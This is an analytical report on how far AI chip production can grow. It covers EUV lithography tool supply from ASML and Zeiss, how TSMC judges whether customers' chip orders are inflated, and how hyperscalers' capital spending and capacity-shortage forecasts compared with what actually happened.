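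Half is probably too low for a ceiling. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, and those sold during 2025 need at most 20 GW of that. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, making the 2025 chips would have occupied about 70 tools, leaving some 200 for phones, computers and everything else. This estimate is approximate because it applies Rubin's requirements to older chips. If those other products still needed 200 tools in 2030, AI could have 500 of the 700, enough for 143 GW a year without taking any wafers from other buyers.

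### How fast the tools work

Patel's 75 wafers an hour looks low next to ASML's specifications. In April 2026, ASML (2026) rated its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, up from 220. The next model should reach 260, and ASML expects a more powerful light source to allow 330 by 2031. Using 230 in Patel's calculation would triple the ceiling to more than 600 GW.

But factories almost certainly don't reach the specified 230 wafers an hour. At that speed, 275 tools would make about 500 million passes a year, and TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers needed at most 70 million in 2025. Memory and other companies' logic chips also use EUV, but they are unlikely to account for the remaining 430 million, and customers wouldn't be queuing for more tools if most of the existing ones were idle. At 75 wafers an hour, the same tools would make about 163 million passes, which fits known output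 much better. Actual speeds are probably lower because many layers need a longer exposure than the specification assumes, and because many of the tools are older, slower models.

It is more reasonable to assume that actual speed will rise in proportion to rated speed:

| Rated wafers an hour | Assumed actual speed | Limit with all 700 tools on AI | Limit with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 75 | 207 GW a year | 103 GW a year |
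| 260 | 85 | 234 GW a year | 117 GW a year |
| 330 | 108 | 297 GW a year | 148 GW a year |

The top row is slightly above Patel's 200 GW because it uses 3.4 tools instead of rounding up to 3.5. The bottom row is too high for 2030 because ASML would have to reach its 2031 speed early and upgrade every old tool to match.

But upgrades add capacity. ASML (2026) describes many of them as software that takes little machine time to install, so customers get more wafers almost at once. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Patel told his interviewer he was leaving such improvements out for simplicity.

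### What a gigawatt requires

The number of wafers per gigawatt may be the least certain input. The earlier example for 2025 used 16,000 good logic wafers per gigawatt for Nvidia's B300, or about 24,000 before discarding faulty dies. Patel's figure for Rubin is 61,000, two and a half times as many. Rubin systems also use 3-nanometre wafers for central processors and networking chips, which the B300 example left out, but Patel's totals don't show whether this explains the gap. If a gigawatt took only 24,000 logic wafers, with 20 passes each and the same amount of memory, it would need about 1.3 million passes, and the ceiling would be about 320 GW a year.

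New manufacturing processes will also change the number of passes per wafer. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses fewer EUV masks in one critical layer. ASML's customers say its more precise EUV tool, High NA, can replace three masks with one. Intel already uses High NA to make some of the processors it sells, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Memory makers, by contrast, are using EUV for more layers, because one EUV exposure can cost less than several on an older machine.

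These changes partly cancel out. Cutting the number of passes for a 3-nanometre wafer from 20 to 16 would raise the 207 GW ceiling to about 233 GW, while adding two passes for each memory wafer would lower it to 177 GW.

Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for this limit, because EUV tools restrict the area of silicon that factories can pattern, not the power it draws. If a new design did the same computation on the same area of silicon with half the power, factories would need twice as many wafers to make chips that draw a gigawatt. The ceiling would fall from 200 GW to 100 GW, even though the world could do as much computing as before.

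### Why ASML and Zeiss expand slowly

Customers could easily afford to pay more for EUV tools. At Patel's prices, the 3.5 tools needed to make a gigawatt's worth of chips each year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices and chipmakers added the whole increase to the price of a single year's chips, the data centre would cost only about 2% more.

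However, spending more can't quickly increase the supply of parts. In the light source, made by an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to make it emit EUV light. Mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss then focus the light. Patel thinks each tool has about 18 of these mirrors, so making 60 tools a year takes roughly 1,000 mirrors. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small defect in a layer or in the curvature can ruin it. The stages that hold the mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity but must stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

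Patel estimates that Zeiss has fewer than 1,000 people doing this work, all highly specialised. ASML's wider supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, any of which could delay a tool.

ASML and Zeiss also had little desire to expand quickly. Patel says that each supplier plans for less than its customers ask for, and that the shortfalls accumulate down the chain. For example, if AI companies need 100 units and Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each plan for 10% less than their customers request, ASML would plan for about 73.

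ASML has also been cautious in its own forecasts. In October 2025, it said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be below those of 2025 (ASML, 2025). It later reported 2025 sales of €32.7 billion, and by October 2026 it expected €44–45 billion for 2026, at least a third more. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* gives the company's projection for 2030 as €44–60 billion, so ASML expects to reach the bottom of that range four years early.

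### How ASML's new plans change the ceiling

ASML raised its production plans twice in 2026 and was considering a third increase by October. In April, it expected to make at least 60 standard EUV tools in 2026 and, if customers wanted them, at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Those increases would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's figure for 2030 in 2028. In an interview transcribed by Earnings Whispers, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that 65 tools was over 50% more than in 2025.

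On the July earnings call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked whether 85 was the ceiling on what ASML and its suppliers could support in 2027. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, instead described it as the balance between demand and supply as ASML then saw it, and said the company would look for ways to do more if customers needed it. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) also records Fouquet saying that ASML could reach the 2027 and 2028 figures in its existing clean rooms.

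Three months later, Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. He was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028 and to extend capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond" (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026), but he announced no further increase for 2027. ASML had strong reason to announce one if it could have made many more tools that year, so 85 tools is probably close to the true limit for 2027.

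ASML has more room to expand after that. It began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, and some customers are already asking to order tools for 2029 and 2030. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML plans to raise prices despite resistance from TSMC, which also gives it more reason to expand.

The table below compares three paths for deliveries. Each starts with 275 tools at the end of 2025 and assumes that all tools are used for AI, that a gigawatt requires 3.5 tools (Patel's figure), and that installation takes six months.

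| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Tools at end of 2030 | Chips made in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's outlook, with even growth from 2027 to 2030 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 705 | 173 GW |
| ASML's July figures, then no growth | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 755 | 184 GW |
| 30% growth every year | 65 | 85 | 110 | 143 | 186 | 864 | 194 GW |

ASML's July figures raise the limit for 2030 by only 7%, and growth of 30% every year raises it by 12%. Most of the tools that will make chips in 2030 already exist or were in Patel's forecast, and many of the extra ones arrive too late to contribute that year. The limit for 2028 is about 121 GW under ASML's plan, and extra tools delivered that year would hardly change it.

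Faster tools make more difference. Dassen pointed out that the 30% increase in tools for 2027 amounts to about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML will have stopped shipping its older, slower model. If deliveries grew by 30% a year and all the tools sped up in line with ASML's 2031 target, the limit for 2030 would be about 288 GW. If 200 of those tools were reserved for other products, about 203 GW would be left for AI, almost exactly Patel's original number.

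A different wafer requirement could still change that result by half. An estimator who could interview only one company about the EUV ceiling might therefore learn more by asking Nvidia how many wafers of each type go into a rack of Rubin chips than by interviewing ASML.

### Bottlenecks that companies have overcome

Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people had spent years naming bottlenecks and concluding that AI compute couldn't grow past them. CoWoS packaging was the main limit a couple of years earlier, then power, then chips. When developers couldn't get grid connections, they installed gas turbines on site. He expected the industry to find a way around EUV tools as well.

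Forecasters have had trouble predicting which stage of the supply chain will limit output next. In its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the source of the chip forecast in the previous section, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. Within chip production, the shortage has since moved from packaging to memory and then spread to logic.

Patel answers that packaging plants, data centres and power equipment are simpler than chip factories and take less time to build, and that AI has already taken most of the wafers it can from phones and computers. The earlier shortages fit this account. Each limited supply for a time, and forecasters went wrong when they assumed the limit would last longer than it took to build more or find a substitute. ASML's lead times are longer, but it still raised deliveries by more than 50% in 2026. The case for a limit based on EUV tools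 is strong for 2028 and considerably weaker for 2031.

#### Going back to older factories

The interviewer also proposed making 7-nanometre chips, which factories can produce without EUV by exposing each fine layer several times on older deep-ultraviolet machines, as Chinese manufacturers do. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its much newer B100 performs only about three times as many. Some of that improvement came from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip. He suggested the old factories might add 50 to 100 GW.

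Patel agreed that this could happen if AI companies wanted compute badly enough, but thought the comparison made the old chips look better than they are. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic and its later chips for shorter numbers, which need less work per operation. Large models also run on many chips at once (DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one across 160), and the chips spend time exchanging data. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of a terabyte a second. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to move over the slower connections between chips and racks.

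His main example compares Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. When running DeepSeek's model or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better than Hopper, although its raw arithmetic is only two or three times faster. But Patel notes that both generations use the same manufacturing process, so design and networking must account for most of the 20-fold gain, and engineers could bring at least some of that to a 7-nanometre chip. In reply, he accepts this for some improvements but says that others are impossible on the older process.

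Patel also argues that engineers can probably do anything with packaging at 3 nanometres that they can do at 7. That is a good reason to prefer 3-nanometre chips, but if EUV tools limit their supply, worse chips from idle older factories would still add to total compute.

Falling back on 7-nanometre chips might not add much compute. The interviewer guessed that the world has about 150,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre capacity, or 1.8 million a year. At Patel's 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, that would make about 30 GW of chips a year, and at the B300's 24,000 it would make 75 GW. If each chip did a tenth as much useful work per watt as a Rubin chip, 30 GW of them would do only as much work as 3 GW of Rubin chips. They would also need a lot of memory, which is already scarce and accounts for around 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's estimate.

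### Limits set by skilled workers

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt base a ceiling on people instead of machines. They conclude that shortages of trained workers make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will bring cumulative compute above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. They think this makes some scenarios in which AI soon transforms society less likely, but they still consider a significant expansion of chip production plausible. The published abstract gives no method, so it isn't clear which workers they expect to run short or how they converted the shortage into a number of operations.

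If the figure counts ordinary arithmetic operations, lithography would stop growth long before this labour ceiling did. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak, or 6 × 10²² a year. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2026 would need about 800,000 years to perform 10³⁶. Even a generous version of the EUV ceiling stays far below that. Suppose factories added 300 GW of chips every year from 2027 to 2034, each gigawatt held 10 million H100-equivalents (more than ten times OpenAI's figure for 2025), and all of these chips, including those not yet made, ran from the start of 2027. By the end of 2034 they would have performed about 1.2 × 10³⁴ operations, roughly 1% of the limit.

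A shortage of workers could still limit the number of EUV tools. Suppose a third of Zeiss's specialists can each train one newcomer at a time, and training takes two years. The workforce would grow by a third every two years, or about 15% a year. To support 30% more tools a year, Zeiss would also have to raise output per worker by about 13% a year. An interviewer could replace these invented numbers by asking Zeiss how long training takes, how many specialists can teach, and how many trainees leave.

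AI itself might relieve some of the shortage. One engineer who builds AI models for an American chip factory guessed that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, chip manufacturing would grow only 20–30% faster over the next two or three years. That would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to about 17–18%. After three years, the world would have 8–11% more advanced capacity than it otherwise would.

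He argues that AI could plan factories and analyse defects much faster, but engineers would still have to wait for ASML's tools and run real wafers through thousands of steps, which can take months each time. He doesn't expect a shortage of technicians to be a lasting limit, because entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks and better teaching could expand them. That seems to conflict with Negele and colleagues, but they may have had different workers in mind, since a factory can train a technician to replace parts much faster than Zeiss can train someone to make an EUV mirror.

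The engineer describes his estimate as a guess, and his starting point of 14% may already be too low. TSMC's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers seems to have grown by 23–32% a year since early 2024. ASML's planned deliveries for 2026 would add about 24% to the world's stock of EUV tools, before counting any increase in the tools' speed.

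## How TSMC checks what its customers say they need

TSMC has to forecast demand for chips much as outsiders forecast supply, by asking the companies involved. A leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so TSMC has to choose its size long before customers order the chips. Those customers have reasons to exaggerate how many they will need. If TSMC believes too much of what they say, it will pay for idle factories, but if it believes too little, AI companies will get fewer chips around 2029 than they could have had, whatever they are willing to pay by then.

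### What Wei asked and what TSMC spent

In January 2026, an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether the demand for AI was a bubble. Wei answered that he was "very nervous" too (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC was about to invest $52–56 billion in one year, and he said doing so carelessly would be a disaster. He had therefore spent three or four months questioning TSMC's customers, who design the chips, and then the cloud companies that buy from those customers.

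Wei asked the cloud companies what they used AI for, and they showed him evidence that it was helping their businesses grow. He also checked their finances and concluded that the companies were "very rich". When he asked whether they would have enough electricity, one told him it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that the real bottleneck was TSMC's silicon. TSMC also looked at supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment, and Wei reported no problems so far.

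Cloud companies can correct double counting that chip designers can't see. Patel says that many data centres could hold either Nvidia's chips or the cloud company's own. Suppose a cloud company is building 1 GW of space. Nvidia expects to fill 0.7 GW of it, and the company's in-house chip team expects to fill 0.6 GW. TSMC would receive requests for 1.3 GW of chips, and only the cloud company would know that it has room for 1 GW.

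The cloud companies' answers are less independent than they look, however. According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic are the biggest customers of all these companies. If Amazon and Google both expect to host the same growth at Anthropic, adding up their forecasts counts that growth twice. A slump at Anthropic would also make both forecasts wrong. And cloud companies would rather see TSMC build too much than too little, because TSMC would bear most of the cost of an idle factory, so the one that told Wei to worry only about silicon had an interest in his believing it.

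By October, TSMC had also sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and judged the cloud companies well prepared, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a partial transcript of that month's earnings call. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) also describes the visits, but cites a June report that developers had begun building only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. TSMC's judgment and the June report could both be true if the delays were mostly at smaller developers' sites.

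TSMC raised its spending plans as the year went on:

| Earnings call | Capital budget for 2026 | Expected sales growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | close to 30% |
| April | towards the top of that range | above 30% |
| July | $60–64 billion | slightly above 40% |
| October | $60–64 billion | about 44% |

TSMC had spent $40.9 billion in 2025, so the midpoint of its January budget was 32% higher and the midpoint of its July budget was 52% higher. In April, Wei said TSMC was trying to bring forward as much equipment as it could (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It was also adding 3-nanometre capacity, although it does not normally expand a process that has reached its planned size. Morningstar, an investment research firm, thinks the July increase was a response to hyperscalers raising their own budgets for 2027. In October, TSMC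 raised its sales forecast again but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

An estimator can't convert these budgets directly into wafers. TSMC says that a production line of a given size costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3, so 52% more spending buys less than 52% more capacity. Larger announcements can be even harder to use. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing it to $265 billion. When an analyst asked for a schedule, Wei said that it would depend on the market (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company announced another $100 billion for the United States in December. Neither sum came with dates, so an estimator can't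 infer much from them about output in 2029.

TSMC may not spend its full 2026 budget by the end of the year. It spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters, or $40.6 billion in total. To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 24% more than in its largest quarter of the year so far. The timing of payments may explain some of this. But chipmaking equipment is scarce, and if tools arrive late, TSMC could spend less than it budgeted even though demand was far higher than it had expected.

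### Why customers order more than they need

Suppose a supplier has 100 units and two buyers each need 80. The supplier divides what it has in proportion to their orders. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 and the other still orders 80, the first gets 67 and the second only 33. So both order 160, and each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 320 units when the buyers need only 160.

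Orders could grow further. A buyer whose rival has ordered 160 would have to order 640 to get the 80 it needs. If buyers can cancel for free, they have little reason to hold back. And if the supplier responds by building capacity for 320, half of it will be idle.

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analysed this as a game between retailers who share a manufacturer's uncertain output. They showed that retailers who fear a shortage order more than they would if supply were plentiful. In a companion article the same year, they described how Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular LaserJet printer and saw orders surge. The company's managers couldn't tell which orders were real until the shortage ended and many resellers cancelled theirs.

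Orders can also swing more than demand even when no customer exaggerates its needs. Suppose a company uses 100 chips a month and waits three months for delivery, so it keeps 300 on order. Its use rises to 110 a month, and it expects the increase to last. It now needs 330 on order, so that month it orders 140 chips, 110 to cover its use and 30 to increase the number on order. A 10% rise in use has produced a 40% rise in orders. With a twelve-month wait, it would order 230. Lee and colleagues proved that this effect grows with the delivery time, and few products take longer to deliver than advanced chips and the machines that make them. They also proved that suppliers who treat orders as a direct measure of demand pass the effect up the chain.

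A supplier can remove the reward for exaggerating by changing how it shares out scarce units. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, proved that buyers order too much when units are rationed in proportion to orders, and under many similar rules, but order exactly what they need under others. One such rule offers every buyer an equal share, then divides whatever the smaller buyers don't want among the rest. With 100 units to share, a buyer that needs 30 gets 30, and one that needs 80 gets 70. The larger buyer would still get 70 if it ordered 160, and the smaller one would only receive units it couldn't use if it ordered more than 30.

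Equal shares would make no sense at TSMC, because Nvidia and a start-up would be entitled to the same number of wafers. Cachon and Lariviere also showed that no rule that gets buyers to order honestly can maximise their combined profits. Lee and colleagues suggest allocating by past sales instead, since buyers can't change those by inflating their orders. That works when demand is steady, but in a market that grows about 2.5-fold a year, it would favour whoever was largest last year.

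Inflated orders can increase supply. Cachon and Lariviere found that a supplier may build more capacity under an allocation rule that encourages buyers to exaggerate than under one that leads them to order only what they need. If TSMC expanded capacity because of inflated orders in 2026, it could produce more AI chips in 2029, provided that demand had caught up by then.

Customers would also have less reason to exaggerate if TSMC charged more. If the supplier in the example raised its price until the buyers wanted only 100 units in total, it could fill every order and nobody would gain by ordering extra. TSMC says its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic", and Patel says it is not raising prices, while memory makers have raised theirs a lot. This suggests that phantom orders are a bigger problem at TSMC than at SK Hynix or Micron.

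#### Cisco's write-off

In 2000, Cisco, the leading maker of internet routers, couldn't get components fast enough to meet its orders. Customers who faced long waits placed duplicate orders with its rivals and planned to buy from whoever delivered first. Cisco treated the orders it received as real demand and promised to buy large quantities of parts. *Inside Cisco's $2 Billion Blunder* (Kaihla, 2002) describes a similar problem one step up the supply chain. When three contract manufacturers competed to build the same 10,000 routers, chipmakers received enquiries about chips for 30,000.

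When the dot-com boom ended, Cisco's sales fell by 30% in one quarter of early 2001, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

Cisco would have overestimated demand even if it had found every duplicate order, because many internet and telecoms companies sincerely expected to need the equipment until they lost their funding. So Wei's check on the cloud companies' finances is at least as useful as his questions about how many chips they want. TSMC doesn't have to stockpile parts as Cisco did, and it can move some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. But if AI demand collapsed, phone and computer makers probably wouldn't fill all the factories TSMC is now building.

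### What makes an order believable

A customer can show that it believes its own forecast by agreeing to lose money if the forecast is wrong. Patel says Nvidia offered TSMC non-cancellable, non-returnable orders, perhaps with deposits, much earlier than Google or Amazon did. He gives this as one reason Nvidia gets most of the 3-nanometre supply. Google and Amazon also had setbacks with their own chips, one of which was delayed by a couple of quarters, so TSMC had less reason to rely on their forecasts.

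The earlier example shows how much binding terms matter. Suppose a buyer gains $1 from each chip it can use and loses $1 on each one it can't, and its rival orders honestly. If supply stays short, doubling its order to 160 gets the buyer 17 extra chips. If the supplier has enough for everyone, the buyer must pay for 80 chips it can't use. Doubling is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of ample supply is below about 17%. If the buyer could cancel for free, doubling would be worthwhile whenever there was any chance of a shortage.

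Binding terms therefore deter exaggeration least when everyone is sure that chips will be scarce. In October, Wei said publicly that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). A customer that believes him could feel fairly safe signing a non-cancellable order for more than it needs.

A binding order also gives the supplier little protection if the buyer can't pay. Patel says that for about four months suppliers of computing power refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, and changed their minds once it had raised more. A deposit protects the supplier better than a signature because the supplier already has the cash. It also covers some of the cost of expansion, though a deposit of 10% still leaves the supplier exposed if the buyer fails.

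TSMC can also check whether the customer has secured everything else it needs, such as memory, circuit boards and data-centre space. If a customer orders logic dies for a million chips but has reserved memory for only 600,000, TSMC can ask about the other 400,000. To hide an inflated order, the customer would have to inflate its orders for all the other parts too, and make deposits on some of them. According to Patel, TSMC made this kind of check when it called memory and circuit-board makers before committing capacity to Nvidia.

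The suppliers could still mislead each other by accident. A memory maker may have expanded because it heard that TSMC was expanding, and TSMC may then take the extra memory as proof that demand is real. A data centre under construction is better evidence because someone outside the chip industry has paid for it, but it doesn't show which company's chips will go inside.

These checks take time, so a sudden request is harder to believe than one a customer has discussed for years. TSMC says it now works with customers at least two to three years ahead. In the third quarter of 2025, by Patel's account, planned production of Google's TPUs rose several times within six weeks, and Google had to explain to TSMC why it needed so much more so soon. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had foreseen its needs before Google foresaw its own. When Google later asked for still more, TSMC had almost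 no capacity left for 2026.

Wei told investors in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" when capacity is tight. Patel disagrees, saying TSMC would rather give wafers to Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose processor, than to Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, because TSMC expects steadier growth from ordinary processors. If Patel is right, the ceiling on AI compute is lower, because AI companies can't get as large a share of advanced wafers as their willingness to pay would suggest, at least until TSMC trusts their demand to last.

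### Planning for less than customers ask

Suppliers to the chip industry have good reason to fear even a slowdown in growth. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and demand for its chips grows by 20%, so it buys 20 more. The next year demand grows by 10%, so it needs only 12 more. The machine maker's sales have fallen by 40% even though demand for chips is still growing. If demand for chips stops growing, the machine maker sells only replacements.

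Patel says companies in the supply chain, wary after past booms and busts, constantly tell his firm its forecasts are too high. When a forecast comes true, they tell him next year's is still too high. Patel sells those forecasts, so he isn't neutral, but TSMC's packaging expansion did end up well above its 2024 plan.

Even if a supplier fully believes its customers, it may build less capacity than they ask for. Suppose TSMC sells wafers for $100 that cost it $34, a margin close to its gross margin in 2026, and must commit the full cost in advance. One more unit of capacity earns $66 if a customer wants it and loses $34 if nobody does. TSMC should keep adding capacity until the chance that someone wants the next unit drops to 34%. It would then have somewhat more capacity than it needs to meet the median demand forecast.

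But TSMC has so little competition that many of the customers it turns away will wait. If three quarters of them do, an extra unit earns only a quarter of $66, or $16.50, because TSMC would have made the other sales later anyway. It should then stop building while there is still a 67% chance that someone wants the next unit. Its best plan is now well below its median forecast of demand, even though the forecast hasn't changed. Stronger competition from Intel or Samsung might therefore do more to speed up TSMC's expansion than further reassurance from cloud companies would.

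TSMC's own sales forecasts have been low. In January, it expected sales to grow by nearly 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. They grew by 36% in 2025, and TSMC now expects 44% growth in 2026. The five-year forecast could then hold only if growth fell to about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029, but TSMC expects sales in the last quarter of 2026 to be 58% higher than a year earlier. Its forecast of 30% growth for 2026 was also too low. That would have brought in about $159 billion, while 44% would bring in about $176 billion. Some of the difference may come from higher wafer prices, but TSMC also got more wafers from existing factories by converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and raising productivity.

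*TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang 2026) quotes Wei as saying in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply". He added that chipmaking equipment was also scarce, that equipment makers blamed component shortages, and that AI's growth had left the whole supply chain unprepared. Six weeks later, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC had already limited its plans to the equipment it could get. An estimator who heard only Huang's statement might conclude that TSMC could easily build more.

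Google's late request is weaker evidence that TSMC was too cautious, because TSMC couldn't have discounted an order that Google hadn't yet placed. If Patel has the sequence right, Google made the original mistake, and even a perfect survey of its plans in early 2025 would have underestimated how many chips it would need. Only someone who also asked Anthropic would have learned that Google would need more.

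In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s 20-Fab Buildout Fall Short as AI Chip Demand Doubles Equipment Orders* (2026) suggested that TSMC's estimates of the equipment it would need had nearly doubled within two quarters. The article is an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news story. It attributes the statement to Wei but calls him co-chief operating officer, so the speaker may have been another executive. No transcript of the speech appears to be public. The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget rose by only 15% between January and July, so if the report is accurate, most of the extra equipment must be for later years.

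A doubling would suggest that TSMC's earlier estimate was far too low, but it could also be partly exaggerated. TSMC competes with other customers for scarce machines, so it has the same reason to over-order as the buyers in the example. ASML must decide how many of those requests to believe before it hires and trains people to build the tools. It could ask TSMC what Wei asked the cloud companies, starting with which buildings will be ready for the machines and who has already paid for the wafers.

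## What cloud companies say about their own capacity

C.C. Wei could question cloud companies in private before committing TSMC's money. Most outsiders must rely on what those companies tell investors each quarter about their spending and whether they can serve all their customers. Since 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet have usually spent more than they first planned, and shortages have lasted longer than Microsoft and Amazon said they would.

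### Spending plans and outcomes

Each realisation ratio below is a company's capital spending for the year divided by its first plan for that year, or by the midpoint if the plan was a range. Alphabet and Amazon said only that their spending would rise in 2024, so their ratios start in 2025.

| Company and year | First plan | Actual spending | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | $30–35 billion | $39.2 billion | 1.21 |
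| Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | 1.16 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $75 billion | $91.4 billion | 1.22 |
| Amazon, 2025 | about $105 billion | $128.3 billion | 1.22 |

All three companies also raised their plans for 2026, by 10–11%. By August, Amazon's plan had risen from about $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet's from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta's from $115–135 billion to $130–145 billion. According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of disclosures by 42 companies, the three and Microsoft together planned to spend $730 billion in 2026, 78% more than in 2025.

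An estimator could multiply the first plans for 2027 by 1.22, the highest ratio in the table, to get an upper limit on spending. That limit wouldn't be very safe, because the three ratios for 2025 come from the same boom and are closer to one observation than to three.

Microsoft often says whether its spending growth will speed up or slow down that year instead of giving a figure. In January 2025, it expected spending to grow more slowly in the fiscal year ending June 2026 than in the year before. It repeated this forecast in July and reversed it in October. Spending that fiscal year was $145 billion, up about 65%.

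For the next quarter, Microsoft sometimes gives a minimum:

| Quarter | Guidance | Actual spending | Ratio to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | over $30 billion | $34.9 billion | 1.16 |
| April–June 2026 | over $40 billion | $41.0 billion | 1.03 |
| July–September 2026 | over $50 billion | $45.2 billion | 0.90 |

Microsoft presumably expected to spend somewhat more than each minimum, so the true ratios are lower. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) attributes the latest shortfall to outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

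An accounting change can distort these ratios. In April 2026, Microsoft planned to spend about $190 billion in the calendar year, and by October it expected to spend about $170 billion, a ratio of 0.89. But in July, Microsoft (2026) had extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's life much like a purchase, and Microsoft counts the lease's whole value as capital spending on the day it begins. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rent. This cut the plan to $175 billion without changing what Microsoft was building. Late deliveries account for the other $5 billion, so the ratio on a consistent definition is 170 ÷ 175, or 0.97.

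### Microsoft's predictions about its shortage

In October 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of data centres and power, and that capacity it had leased from others was running late. He expected supply to catch up with some of the demand in the first half of 2025. Microsoft has moved the date several times since then. (Its fiscal year ends in June.)

| Date of call | What Microsoft said | Earliest end of the shortage |
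|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2024 | "some of that supply demand will match up" in the second half of the fiscal year | January–June 2025 |
| 29 January 2025 | "roughly in line with near-term demand" by the end of the fiscal year | June 2025 |
| 30 July 2025 | constrained "through the first half of our fiscal year" | December 2025 |
| 29 October 2025 | constrained "through at least the end of our fiscal year" | June 2026 |
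| 28 January 2026 | demand exceeds supply | no date |
| 29 April 2026 | constrained "at least through 2026" | December 2026 |
| 29 July 2026 | demand exceeds supply | no date |
| 28 October 2026 | demand exceeds supply | no date |

In January 2025, Microsoft expected the shortage to end in five months. Fifteen months later, it expected the shortage to last at least eight more. The later forecast is also safer because it gives only a minimum, so a longer shortage can't disprove it as it did the January 2025 forecast.

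Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, has been open about misjudging when the company's capacity shortage would ease. According to Microsoft's transcript, she said in July 2025 that she had predicted June and now hoped for December. In October, she told investors, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not."

Microsoft's shortage seems to owe more to changes in demand than in supply, so its data centres were not necessarily 18 months late. Hood said in July 2025 that Microsoft was adding chips and leases as fast as it could while demand kept growing, and the company then spent more than its guidance. The day before the October call, it announced that OpenAI had committed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. By January 2026, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future sales that Microsoft had under contract, so a new contract with a single customer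 could push back the expected end of the shortage.

The shortage also depends on how Microsoft divides its AI chips between Azure, its cloud business, and its own products and researchers. Hood said in January 2026 that Azure's sales would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if Azure had received all the AI chips installed in the previous two quarters.

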